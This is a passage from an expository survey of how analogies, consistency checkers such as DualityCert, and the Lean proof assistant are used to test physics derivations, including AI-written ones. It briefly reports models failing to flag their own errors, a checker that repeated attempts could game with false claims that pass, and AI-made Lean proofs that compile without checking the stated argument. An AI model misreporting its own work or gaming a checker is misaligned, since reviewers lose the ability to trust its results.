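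In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Stephan Hartmann and colleagues used probabilities to analyse the problem. They found that the support from analogue experiments levels off, so under plausible starting assumptions even a very large range of them would not be conclusive.

Nappo and Cangiotti agree that the case for a shared assumption is weak, but think the sceptics' argument rules out too much. Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from shadows by assuming that light travels in straight lines there, which nobody had confirmed either. They defend a smaller role for the experiments, based on material analogy. Tracing Hawking's radiation back in time leads to wavelengths so short that his model probably fails. The fluid model has the same problem, because a fluid is made of atoms and cannot carry waves much shorter than the distance between them. If the fluid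 radiates anyway, this particular failure may not matter for black holes.

This seems the most reasonable position. The experiments address one specific doubt, and the case for applying the result to black holes rests on a physical similarity that people can examine, not on the matching equations alone. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) makes a similarly limited case that the experiments test how robust Hawking's type of calculation is but leave quantum gravity open.

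### Analogies in the language of category theory

A program can still check whether a proposed dictionary is consistent. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, offers a general way to do this. A category consists of objects, arrows between them and a rule for combining successive arrows. A functor maps one category to another and preserves this rule.

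In *Types of Relations*, Ott and Jäkel (2025) define an analogy as a functor that also maps true statements to true ones. Their example compares the solar system to a hydrogen atom. The obvious mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electron. But a perverse mapping also meets the definition. It pairs the sun with the electron and the planets with the nucleus, and swaps "is more massive than" with "revolves around". The true statement that the sun is more massive than Mars then becomes the true statement that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

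The perverse dictionary fails only when the encoding includes causes. In the atom, attraction causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. The dictionary turns this into the claim that attraction causes the sun to be more massive than Venus, which is false. So the check depends on which relations someone encoded. The obvious dictionary passes because Ott and Jäkel encoded an early model of the atom, and real electrons don't orbit like planets. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes the same limitation more generally, saying that category theory relates structures but doesn't supply their content.

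### Matching invariants with DualityCert

Physics has its own tests for some analogies. Two quantum field theories are dual if they describe the same physics with different ingredients. Seiberg duality is the claim that certain pairs of theories are dual at low energies. The original evidence for it is that the theories in each pair have matching invariants, which are quantities that must agree between dual theories. In *DualityCert*, Yu (2026) turned a set of these tests into a program.

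| Family of checks | What the program tests |
|---|---|
| Anomalies | Certain sums over the particles' charges agree between the theories, and others cancel within each |
| Superpotential | Every term in the formula for the interactions respects the symmetries and has a total R-charge of 2 |
| Central charge | A number calculated from the R-charges agrees |
| Chiral ring | Counts of certain simple combinations of fields agree, up to a limit |

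The R-charge is a number that each field has under a particular symmetry. One of the anomaly sums adds up the cubes of these charges for all the matter particles called fermions. In one case of Seiberg's original example, the first theory has 8 fermions with charge 1 and 30 with charge −3/5. The second has 3 with charge 1, 20 with −2/5 and 25 with −1/5. The sums are

$$8 - 30\cdot\tfrac{27}{125} = 1.52 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 - 20\cdot\tfrac{8}{125} - 25\cdot\tfrac{1}{125} = 1.52.$$

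Without the last 25 fermions, the second sum would be 1.72 and the claim would fail. Such different lists are much less likely to agree by accident than units are to match.

However, the four families are not independent. The central charge is a fixed combination of two of the anomaly sums, so it must match whenever those sums match. Deleting an interaction term changes none of the charges, so only the chiral-ring comparison can detect that error.

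Yu took pairs that passed and damaged one theory in each, then asked language models to repair it. Of the 145 broken claims, 38 had a deleted interaction term, 13 had a flipped sign, 52 had altered R-charges and 42 had a gauge group of the wrong size. The table shows the share of claims the models repaired, averaged over three runs.

| Model | One attempt | Up to 5 rounds, told only that the claim failed | Up to 5 rounds, told which tests failed | Up to 11 independent attempts |
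|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8.3% | 16.6% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 6.9% | 14.0% | 22.8% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11.7% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 54.0% |

Retrying helped all three models, but naming the failed tests clearly helped only Qwen-Plus. Yu also tried splitting eleven attempts between single tries and the two kinds of feedback. This did 14.7 percentage points better than eleven independent attempts for Qwen-Plus, but 10.3 points worse for DeepSeek-Chat and 9.0 for MiniMax-M2.5. Claims with two errors were much harder to repair, and DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 7% of them under any strategy.

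"Repaired" only means that the program accepted the result. It issues a certificate if at least one test passes and none fails, which Yu says is not a proof of duality. Of the 23 tests on its list, the program normally gives a pass or fail for 11 and records the other 12 without a verdict. One of those 12 compares the superconformal index, a more detailed invariant, and runs only on request. The program also takes the R-charges as given instead of deriving them. A true duality could fail the chiral-ring comparison, because the program uses a simplified version of it.

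Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to find a wrong claim that passes. To make this harder, Yu used a stricter chiral-ring comparison for the final verdict on 111 of the 145 claims, and rejected exact copies of the undamaged theory, since any theory matches itself. The benchmark can't show how often false claims pass, because Yu kept a damaged claim only if the program had already rejected it.

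### Analogies that models propose

Models can also look for analogies themselves. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked three models for approaches to 50 biomedical problems. When the models were told only to look in other fields, 150 answers to a problem covered just seven or eight distinct fields. Asking them to write out an analogy first, with paired objects and shared relations, produced about 3.5 times as many. Human raters judged these suggestions more novel than those from the simpler method 78% of the time, and called them reasonable approaches 67% of the time.

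One analogy compares an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground tank, so a program that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater might also predict how the drug spreads through tissue. This is more promising than the rumour analogy, because drug molecules spread locally and don't multiply. But the program also requires a value for how strongly the surroundings bind the substance, and someone would have to measure that for tissue.

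Shen and colleagues built and tested one suggestion for each of four other problems. For one problem, an AI model compared short strands of genetic material, used as drugs, to chess, where a piece's value depends on its position. Adding position-dependent values to a simple statistical model improved its predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons. Researchers can test this change on data, so it doesn't matter much whether the strands really resemble chess. Shen and colleagues picked one promising idea per problem, so their successes don't show how often the analogies work. They say that finding the workable ones remains a bottleneck.

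### Familiar laws in invented worlds

A model that transfers a result must also detect when a familiar law doesn't apply. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examines this using worlds whose physics differs from ours. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of each world, then had to work out its rules, state them precisely, predict outcomes in new situations and review their own work. Each model attempted each world five times.

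In one world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so $F = mv$ replaces $F = ma$. The models passed 6 of 15 trials, and Gemini went back to $F = ma$ in four of its five trials while working out the rules. The models also passed 6 of 15 trials in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, where heavier objects fall faster.

No trial passed in Decay World, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, whether it is the swing of a weight on a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup or the size of an orbit. The models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical answers used a ratio from ordinary physics. Most often, they treated energy as the quantity that decays. For a weight on a spring that starts with a 10-centimetre swing, the world's rule gives

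$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7\ \text{cm}$$

after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks by 1% per second instead, the swing shrinks only as the square root of the energy, and the answer is about 6.1 cm. Both answers are lengths, so a unit check accepts either one.

The score of 0 out of 15 understates how well the models did. They got 37 of the 60 numbers right, but a trial failed if it had a single wrong prediction or if the model used a forbidden word, such as "energy", when stating its rules. Fifteen trials per world is also a small sample, and newer models may do better.

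The models also reviewed their own work poorly. When the rules or predictions contained an error, the model reported none in 5 of 6 trials for $F = mv$, 7 of 9 for Aristotle's physics and 10 of 15 for Decay World. Asking a model whether its own analogy holds is therefore a weak test. It is better to list the assumptions behind the borrowed result and have someone else check each one against the target field.

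## How a proof assistant checks a scientific derivation

To use a proof assistant, an author has to write the definitions, assumptions and conclusion in a formal language and supply a proof. The program then checks that the conclusion follows. This means the author has to state the assumptions behind a borrowed result, which an ordinary paper can leave out. The Lean examples so far dealt only with dimensions, but Lean can check a whole derivation in the same way.

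### A proof in Lean, line by line

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, introduce Lean with a short proof that kinetic energy is never negative. The code first defines a particle that moves along a line:

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The colon means "has type", and ℝ is the type of real numbers, so a particle's mass and velocity are both real numbers. The last line uses the statement `0 < mass` as a type. In Lean, a statement is a type whose values are its proofs, so creating a particle requires a proof that its mass is positive, which is easy to give for a mass of 2 but impossible for −2.

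The next lines define kinetic energy:

```
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

The function takes a particle `p` and returns a real number. The word `noncomputable` is there because Lean's real numbers are exact, with infinitely many digits. Lean can check proofs about them but can't run this definition as a program.

Then come the theorem and its proof:

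```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) :
    0 ≤ kineticEnergy p := by
  unfold kineticEnergy
  have hm := p.mass_pos
  positivity
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that the kinetic energy of every particle `p` is at least zero. The proof follows the word `by`. After each line, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goal.

| Line of the proof | What it does | Remaining goal |
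|---|---|---|
| `unfold kineticEnergy` | replaces the name by its definition | $0 \le \tfrac12 mv^2$ |
| `have hm := p.mass_pos` | takes the proof that the mass is positive out of `p` and names it `hm` | the same |
| `positivity` | combines three facts: ½ and $m$ are positive, and $v^2$ is not negative | none |

Commands like `unfold` and `positivity` are tactics, small programs that build a detailed proof. The kernel then checks that proof against Lean's logical rules. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

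The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are right. If someone forgot the ½ in the definition of kinetic energy, Lean would still accept the same proof that kinetic energy is never negative, because $mv^2$ is never negative either.

### Where a made-up step stops the proof

Suppose an AI-written derivation claims that kinetic energy is always greater than zero, because the square of the velocity is positive. In Lean, this step could be:

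```
have hv : 0 < p.velocity ^ 2 := by positivity
```

Lean reports an error on this line. The particle may be at rest, so `positivity` can only show that the square is not negative. Other faults may instead produce an error message about a type mismatch or a missing hypothesis, according to *FormalRewardBench* (2026).

In Lean, an author can't justify a step by writing "a standard calculation shows". In the quantum field theory study, Claude Opus 4.6 jumped from a constant to a result that depends on $\lambda$. Lean would require a proof that the two are equal for every $\lambda$, and no such proof exists. An author can postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the step provisionally but prints a warning, and a reader can search the file for `sorry`.

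If a text gives a wrong reason for a true step, a Lean tactic may still find a valid proof of that step. An accepted proof therefore establishes the result, but not necessarily the text's argument for it.

A failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false. If we delete the line `have hm := p.mass_pos` from the kinetic-energy proof, Lean rejects the proof even though the theorem is still true. This happens because `positivity` looks for the sign of the mass among the listed facts and doesn't search inside `p`. Proofs also fail because a library lacks some result, or because nobody has found the right argument. Krippendorf and colleagues say that a failed attempt may reveal a gap but does not by itself refute the claim.

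To refute a claim, someone has to prove its negation. One counterexample, a particle with mass 1 and velocity 0, is enough to refute the claim that kinetic energy is always greater than zero.

### Hypotheses and axioms

The claim becomes true with one more assumption:

```
theorem kineticEnergy_pos (p : Particle)
    (h : p.velocity ≠ 0) : 0 < kineticEnergy p
```

Here `h` is a hypothesis. Anyone who applies the theorem to a particle has to prove that this particle is moving. Lean also offers a shortcut:

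```
axiom always_moving (p : Particle) : p.velocity ≠ 0
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This one contradicts the definition, which allows a velocity of 0, though it looks convenient for someone who studies only moving particles. For a particle at rest, the axiom implies that 0 ≠ 0. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any formula, even 1 = 2, in every file that uses this axiom.

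Krippendorf and colleagues discourage physical axioms for this reason. This contradiction is easy to see, but one could be very hard to spot among twenty plausible assumptions about quantum fields. A contradictory hypothesis does less damage. Nothing can satisfy it, so its own theorem is useless, but other theorems are unaffected.

Physics has no agreed list of axioms from which everything else follows, but a derivation can be formalized without one. An author can state the equations of a particular model as hypotheses and prove what follows from them. Someone else can later derive those equations from a deeper theory.

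Physlib is a community-run library of physics in Lean. It covers basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum information, quantum field theory and string theory. It builds on Mathlib, the main Lean library for mathematics, which had 289,120 theorems in September 2026. People review additions to Physlib's core, while a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, has lighter review. How much work it takes to formalize a result depends largely on such libraries, because every concept in a derivation needs a formal definition before anyone can state a theorem about it.

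### The two-Higgs-doublet error

Formalization has revealed at least one substantial error in published physics. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of fields involved in giving particles their mass. A popular extension has two. Its potential $V$ gives the energy for each possible value of the fields. The potential must be stable, meaning that $V$ never falls below some fixed number, because otherwise the energy could decrease without limit. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem, now widely cited, for deciding whether such a potential is stable.

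In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a theorem from an earlier paper to Physlib as a "tick-box exercise". The earlier paper was mathematical and seemed likely to be correct, but formalizing it exposed an error in the argument.

The values of the fields can be described by an overall size $K_0 > 0$ and a vector $k$ with three components and a length of at most 1. The potential is then

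$$V = K_0\,J_2(k) + K_0^2\,J_4(k),$$

where $J_2$ and $J_4$ depend on the model's parameters. The 2006 argument claimed that $V$ is stable exactly when every $k$ satisfies one of two conditions: $J_4(k) > 0$, or $J_4(k) = 0$ and $J_2(k) \ge 0$.

Stability requires a single lower bound on $V$ that holds for all $k$. For any fixed $k$, $V$ does have a lower bound. If $J_4$ is positive, $V$ is an upward-opening parabola in $K_0$ and never falls below $-J_2^2/4J_4$. If $J_4$ is zero and $J_2$ is not negative, $V$ never falls below zero. But these bounds can become arbitrarily low as $k$ varies, so there may be no single bound for all $k$.

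They do so in Tooby-Smith's counterexample, which has

$$J_2(k) = k_2, \qquad J_4(k) = (1-k_1)^2.$$

Here $J_4$ is zero only when $k_1 = 1$. Since $k$ has a length of at most 1, $k_2$ must then be 0, and the 2006 condition holds. Now take $k = (\cos t, -\sin t, 0)$ for a small angle $t$. The lowest value of $V$ is

$$-\frac{\sin^2 t}{4(1-\cos t)^2} \approx -\frac{1}{t^2},$$

which is about −100 for $t = 0.1$ and about −10,000 for $t = 0.01$. There is no lowest value overall, so the potential is unstable. A numerical search that fixed $k$ and increased $K_0$ would miss this, because for each $k$ the energy eventually stops falling.

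Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential satisfies the condition and is unstable, which refutes the 2006 claim. The condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient. A corrected version, also proved in Lean, requires that $J_4$ is never negative and that a single number $c \ge 0$ satisfies $J_2^2 \le 4cJ_4$ for every $k$ where $J_2$ is negative.

The practical consequences are probably small. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists consider only the $J_4$ part when they discuss stability, and the error doesn't affect the 2006 paper's conclusions about that part. Tooby-Smith also doesn't believe it seriously affects the paper's other results, such as those on particle masses.

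Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively to find the error, and he regards the human-written definitions as an extra guarantee that the formal statements mean what physicists intend. To his knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper. He finds it worrying that the paper was also one of the first of its kind that anyone tried to formalize. His worry is reasonable, but we can't tell from a single case how common such errors are.

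### Checking a repaired proof

People found the serious gap in the original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma without a proof assistant, and Lean checked a repair. The lemma concerns an experimenter who receives many copies of a quantum system and has to decide whether they were prepared in a particular state or in one of a set of alternatives. It states how quickly the chance of mistaking an alternative for that state shrinks as the number of copies grows, while the chance of the opposite mistake stays below a fixed limit. The original proof dates from 2010, other researchers found the gap in 2023, and new proofs followed.

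In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) formalized Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof of the lemma and found some minor imprecisions. One step subtracts two relative entropies, which measure how easily one can tell two states apart. These can be infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Lean didn't allow the step, so Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the equation to use only sums. Another step starts from any sequence of states and repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor. An infinite gap would stay infinite, so the proof first has to show that a sequence with a finite gap exists. This was easy to show, and neither problem put the result in doubt.

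Lean's ability to catch these problems depended on a choice of definition. Lean libraries often assign an arbitrary value, such as 0, to a quantity that would otherwise be undefined or infinite. Meiburg and colleagues kept the infinities, which made the proof harder, but they say they would have missed the error if they hadn't.

In October 2025 their proof still assumed a few standard facts of quantum information theory. The work has since become part of Physlib, according to *Lean-Quantum* (2026).

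### Proving a data analysis correct

A proof assistant can also check the program that applies a formula to data. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) did this for the standard way to measure the surface area of a porous solid. Chemists record how much gas sticks to the solid at different pressures, then calculate the area using the 1938 BET theory, named after Brunauer, Emmett and Teller.

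In this theory the gas forms layers, and its average thickness, counted in layers, is

$$\frac{Cx}{(1-x)(1-x+Cx)}.$$

Here $x$ is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas would condense, and $C$ measures how strongly the first layer sticks. The derivation adds up infinitely many layers, and the sums are finite only if $0 < x < 1$. This condition is missing from the 1938 derivation, but a formal proof needs it. Without it, someone could set $C = 100$ and $x = 1.5$ and get about −2 layers of gas.

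To find the area, chemists fit a straight line to part of the data, and the result can depend strongly on which part they choose. When 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements, the highest and lowest areas for some materials differed by more than a factor of five. A Python program called BETSI removes this choice. It tries every run of consecutive data points, discards those that break certain rules and picks one of the rest by a fixed criterion.

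Ugwuanyi and colleagues rewrote this procedure in Lean. They proved that the search misses no run of points, that the fitted line has the smallest possible squared error, and that the selected result satisfies the rules. On 18 of 19 test materials, the Lean version's answers agreed with BETSI's to the limit of the computer's precision. On the remaining material, they differed by about 0.03%, and nobody has worked out why.

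The proofs are about exact real numbers, but the program computes with rounded ones. Ugwuanyi and colleagues argue that this hardly matters here because experimental noise is far larger than the rounding errors. A more serious limitation appeared during development. An early version interpolated between data points with straight lines, whereas BETSI uses smooth curves. It met every formal specification but sometimes chose different data than BETSI did. The developers noticed only because they compared the two programs' results. Many programs can satisfy the same theorems, so ordinary tests were still necessary.

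### How well models write formal physics

In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 200 problems from university textbooks and physics competitions, already stated in Lean. The models had 16 attempts to prove each one. Li and colleagues also tested whether giving the models a library of units and basic laws helped. That library, PhysLib, is separate from the similarly named Physlib.

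| Model | Solved without the library | Solved with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |

The library helped Gemini and Claude a lot, but it helped DeepSeek's small model, which specializes in mathematical proofs, much less. All three general models in the table scored zero on the 34 hardest problems, even with the library.

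These problems also leave out much of the physics. In one, an object's position is $3t^2 - 2t$ metres after $t$ seconds, and the model has to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity is −2 m/s. The formal statement already includes the law for motion under constant acceleration. A model can therefore do well without choosing the right law, even though wrong premises were a leading cause of error in several of the studies of ordinary derivations.

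The scores in the table are far out of date. Krippendorf and colleagues write that, by October 2026, general-purpose models had become very good at proving results in Lean, and the latest ones tended to outperform specialized provers. The tests have also become harder. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) adds graduate-level theoretical physics to Li and colleagues' problems, and *AxQM* (2026) tests models on proofs in a library of quantum mechanics.

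Formalization has also become much cheaper. For *FormalScience* (2026), one physics expert used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 200 physics statements with complete formal proofs within a month, for about $50. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, which Krippendorf and colleagues say would be challenging for a person to review.

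Models remain weaker at writing definitions and organizing libraries. A model gets immediate feedback from Lean on whether a proof works, but no such feedback on whether a definition captures the intended concept.

*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most ambitious AI-assisted example in physics. It constructs the quantum field theory of non-interacting particles and proves that the theory satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. The work took nine months, with help from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The Glimm–Jaffe axioms are properties that a quantum field theory should have, such as looking the same after a rotation. Each one had to be proved, whereas an axiom in Lean is assumed without proof.

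Physicists usually define such a theory as a weighted average over every possible configuration of the field. The usual formula for this average contains a product over all points of space and time that doesn't exist mathematically, so Douglas and colleagues had to construct the average using a theorem by Minlos instead. In their first release, they assumed this theorem and two other known results without proof. They and other Lean users later proved or avoided all three, so the final version relies only on Lean and Mathlib. Assuming these results as axioms was safer than adding new physical assumptions, because all three were established mathematics and the list was public.

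The project also had difficulty with long algebraic calculations, which were among the hardest things to formalize. These calculations are routine in theoretical physics, so the difficulty matters for checking AI-written derivations. Douglas and colleagues wrote this in March 2026 and expected the tools to keep improving quickly.

### Is formalization essential?

Krippendorf and colleagues call formalization an essential layer for AI-driven discoveries in theoretical and computational physics. If the formal statement is faithful to the claim and Lean accepts the proof, confidence in the reasoning no longer depends on the AI. They also point out that some claims cover every model in an infinite class, so no number of tested examples can settle them. Two of the three have a stake in formalization. Sarra works for a company that develops AI tools for it, and Tooby-Smith started Physlib.

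Yu, who built DualityCert, thinks a checker for physics without fixed axioms should encode the field's own consistency tests rather than imitate a proof assistant. Many central results in quantum field theory and string theory rest on physical intuition and consistency tests, not proofs. To Yu's knowledge, no proof assistant has a formal version of Seiberg duality.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a failed proof leaves the question open. Consistency tests can rule out a proposed duality, though passing them doesn't prove it. These tests take so little computation that researchers can run them thousands of times, so they suit the early stages of research, when most ideas are wrong.

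A theory that lacks axioms can still be formalized, with its starting assumptions stated as hypotheses. Yu mentions that Douglas has checked in Lean that the Seiberg–Witten solution, a famous result about a related quantum field theory, follows from a short list of physical postulates. But such a proof adds confidence only if the postulates are less doubtful than the conclusion. For Seiberg duality, the doubtful part is the duality itself, so a proof that assumed it would establish very little.

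"Essential" therefore seems too strong for physics as a whole. In Schwartz's project, Claude's worst error was a formula copied from another system. A formal version could have taken that formula as a hypothesis, and every later step might have passed the check. The field's own tests exposed the bugs in that project. By contrast, the 2006 stability theorem was a precise mathematical claim that turned out to be false, and formalization uncovered an error that had been missed for twenty years.

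Researchers could also combine the two approaches by using Lean to prove that a consistency test follows from the claim it tests and that the program computes the test correctly. Physlib already contains some of the anomaly conditions used in particle physics, which are closely related to those DualityCert tests.

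## When a proof compiles but the scientific claim does not follow

A proof that Lean accepts establishes its formal statement. Whether it also supports a scientific claim depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the formal statement means the same as the claim. Krippendorf and colleagues separate the validity of the proof from whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system in question. Lean checks only the proof's validity. The other two questions require scientific judgment and, where the assumptions concern nature, evidence.

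### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

The formal statement may be weaker than the claim. Suppose the claim is that a stone thrown downwards obeys $v^2 = u^2 + gh$ for every height $h$, which is wrong because the last term should be $2gh$. If the formal statement only requires the formula to hold for *some* height, Lean will accept a proof, because at $h = 0$ the formula reduces to $v^2 = u^2$, which is true. Someone who skims the file could mistake this for a proof of the original claim.

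A statement can also differ from the claim because a symbol has an unusual meaning in Lean. For convenience, Mathlib gives every function a derivative at every point, and sets it to 0 where no derivative exists. If a puck slides towards a wall at one metre per second and bounces straight back at the same speed, its distance from the wall is $|t|$ metres, with the bounce at $t = 0$. This function has no derivative at $t = 0$, so Lean will accept a proof that the puck's velocity is 0 at the moment of the bounce, although in this model the puck never slows down.

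Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous, because they prove anything. The following theorem is supposed to be about a pendulum that someone releases from 10 degrees:

```
theorem slow_pendulum (angle period : ℝ)
    (small : angle ≤ 1/5)      -- limit of 0.2 radians
    (release : angle = 10)     -- released from 10 degrees
    : period = 100 := by
  linarith
```

Ten degrees is about 0.17 radians, which is less than 1/5, so the author's idea is consistent. But no number is both at most 1/5 and equal to 10. The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear equations and inequalities, finds this contradiction and uses it to prove that the period is 100. It could prove that the period is 3 in the same way. A dimensional check doesn't catch the mistake, because degrees and radians are both pure numbers.

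The conclusion can also be part of a definition:

```
noncomputable def period (length g : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (length / g)

theorem period_formula (length g : ℝ) :
    period length g = 2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (length / g) := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves that two expressions are equal by definition. The file contains nothing about a string, a swing or a force, and it would still compile if someone changed the 2 to a 7 in both places. This is obvious in ten lines of code, but much harder to notice when the definition is in another file and has a credible-sounding name.

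Finally, a theorem can accurately represent a model that doesn't describe nature. Lean can check a proof that the diffusion equation conserves the total amount of whatever is spreading. The proof stays valid when someone applies the equation to a rumour, but rumours aren't conserved, and no proof assistant can test whether the equation was the right choice.

### What happened to quantum mechanics in *FormalScience*

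For *FormalScience*, one expert produced 200 formal physics statements with AI help. All 200 compile, but GPT-4.1-mini judged that only 72% preserved the logical content of the originals, even though the expert had reviewed the drafts and sent some back for revision. The 72% is rough, because a second, smaller AI judge gave systematically lower scores in the parts of the study that both judged.

*FormalScience* sorts the changes, which it calls semantic drift, into four kinds. One proof can show several.

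| Kind of drift | What changes | What Lean checked in one example | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | Physics notation shrinks to simpler objects | $z z^* = \lvert z\rvert^2$ for a complex number, in place of a calculation with quantum states | Over 75% of quantum mechanics proofs |
| Abstraction elevation | An abstract property or a hypothesis replaces a calculation | $x - 0 = x$, in place of an integral for the energy of a charge | About 25% of all proofs |
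| Proof strategy substitution | The proof reaches the same conclusion by another route | An identity between second derivatives, without the differentiation in the written solution | About 33% of all proofs |
| Implicit premise selection | Unstated assumptions become explicit hypotheses | A derivative, with conditions that rule out division by zero | About 25% of all proofs |

Implicit premise selection is an improvement because it makes explicit the assumptions that physicists tend to leave unsaid, but it occurred without any other drift in only 2% of the examples.

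Notational collapse is the most serious. In the example in the table, the Lean code represents a quantum state, which is a vector, by a single complex number. The same shortcut does even more damage to operators, the objects that represent position and momentum in quantum mechanics. The order in which operators act makes a difference, and position $X$ and momentum $P$ satisfy the commutation relation

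$$XP - PX = i\hbar.$$

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle follows from the relation $xp - px = i\hbar$, where $x$ and $p$ are the position and momentum operators. If someone replaces the operators with ordinary numbers, the left side is always zero. They can then drop the relation, which leaves a proof with no quantum mechanics in it, or keep it as a hypothesis, which amounts to assuming $0 = i\hbar$. Since $\hbar$ is not zero, that hypothesis is contradictory, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

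*FormalScience* attributes much of the drift to gaps in Mathlib, which had no direct support for the usual notation of quantum states or for vector calculus, so drift should become less common as physics libraries grow. In the meantime, the compile rate does not indicate how much drift there is. When models had one attempt at each statement, 14.5% of GPT-5.1's formal statements compiled, and the judge found that 76.5% preserved the logic. For Kimina, a small model that specializes in formalization, 51.5% compiled and 10.5% preserved the logic.

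### A valid proof for a faulty derivation

Even a faithful statement with a valid proof may leave the written derivation unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem,

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge -1,$$

with a wrong proof that factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. The theorem had gained a proof, and the argument that they had submitted was as wrong as before.

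A Lean proof can compile even when the written proof it was based on is wrong. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only whether the Lean proof establishes the theorem, so if the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

The main case in the paper is OpenAI's proof, from September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a written proof together with a Lean formalization. One lemma in the written proof concerns an equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction, and bounds the solution $\varphi = N^{-1}F$ in terms of $F$. Bastounis and colleagues compare it with the closest result in the Lean code:

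$$\text{written: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^{r}}$ is the largest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The written proof requires four more derivatives of $F$ than it controls in the solution, and the Lean proof requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. Both proofs sum a series over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The terms in the written proof shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

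Another mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version includes an additional quantity and uses a different argument, so neither bound simply follows from the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem itself holds. But the Lean code does not check the written lemma. This hardly matters to a reader who needs only the final theorem. It matters to a scientist who borrows an intermediate bound, or who reads the derivation to find out whether the result carries over to another system. A fabricated derivation could also accompany a correct theorem with a sound Lean proof. Checking the text requires formalizing its intermediate results as written, as well as the final theorem.

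### Buzzard's four questions

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a long-running project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, responded in November with the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposes four questions that people should ask before they rely on AI-generated Lean code:

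1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept the proof?

For many of the OpenAI papers, the first question is still unanswered, and for some the answer is no. Buzzard counts 290 results that come with Lean code. In about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem of the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI described the files as Lean code that goes with the papers and never claimed that they covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations before they were finished.

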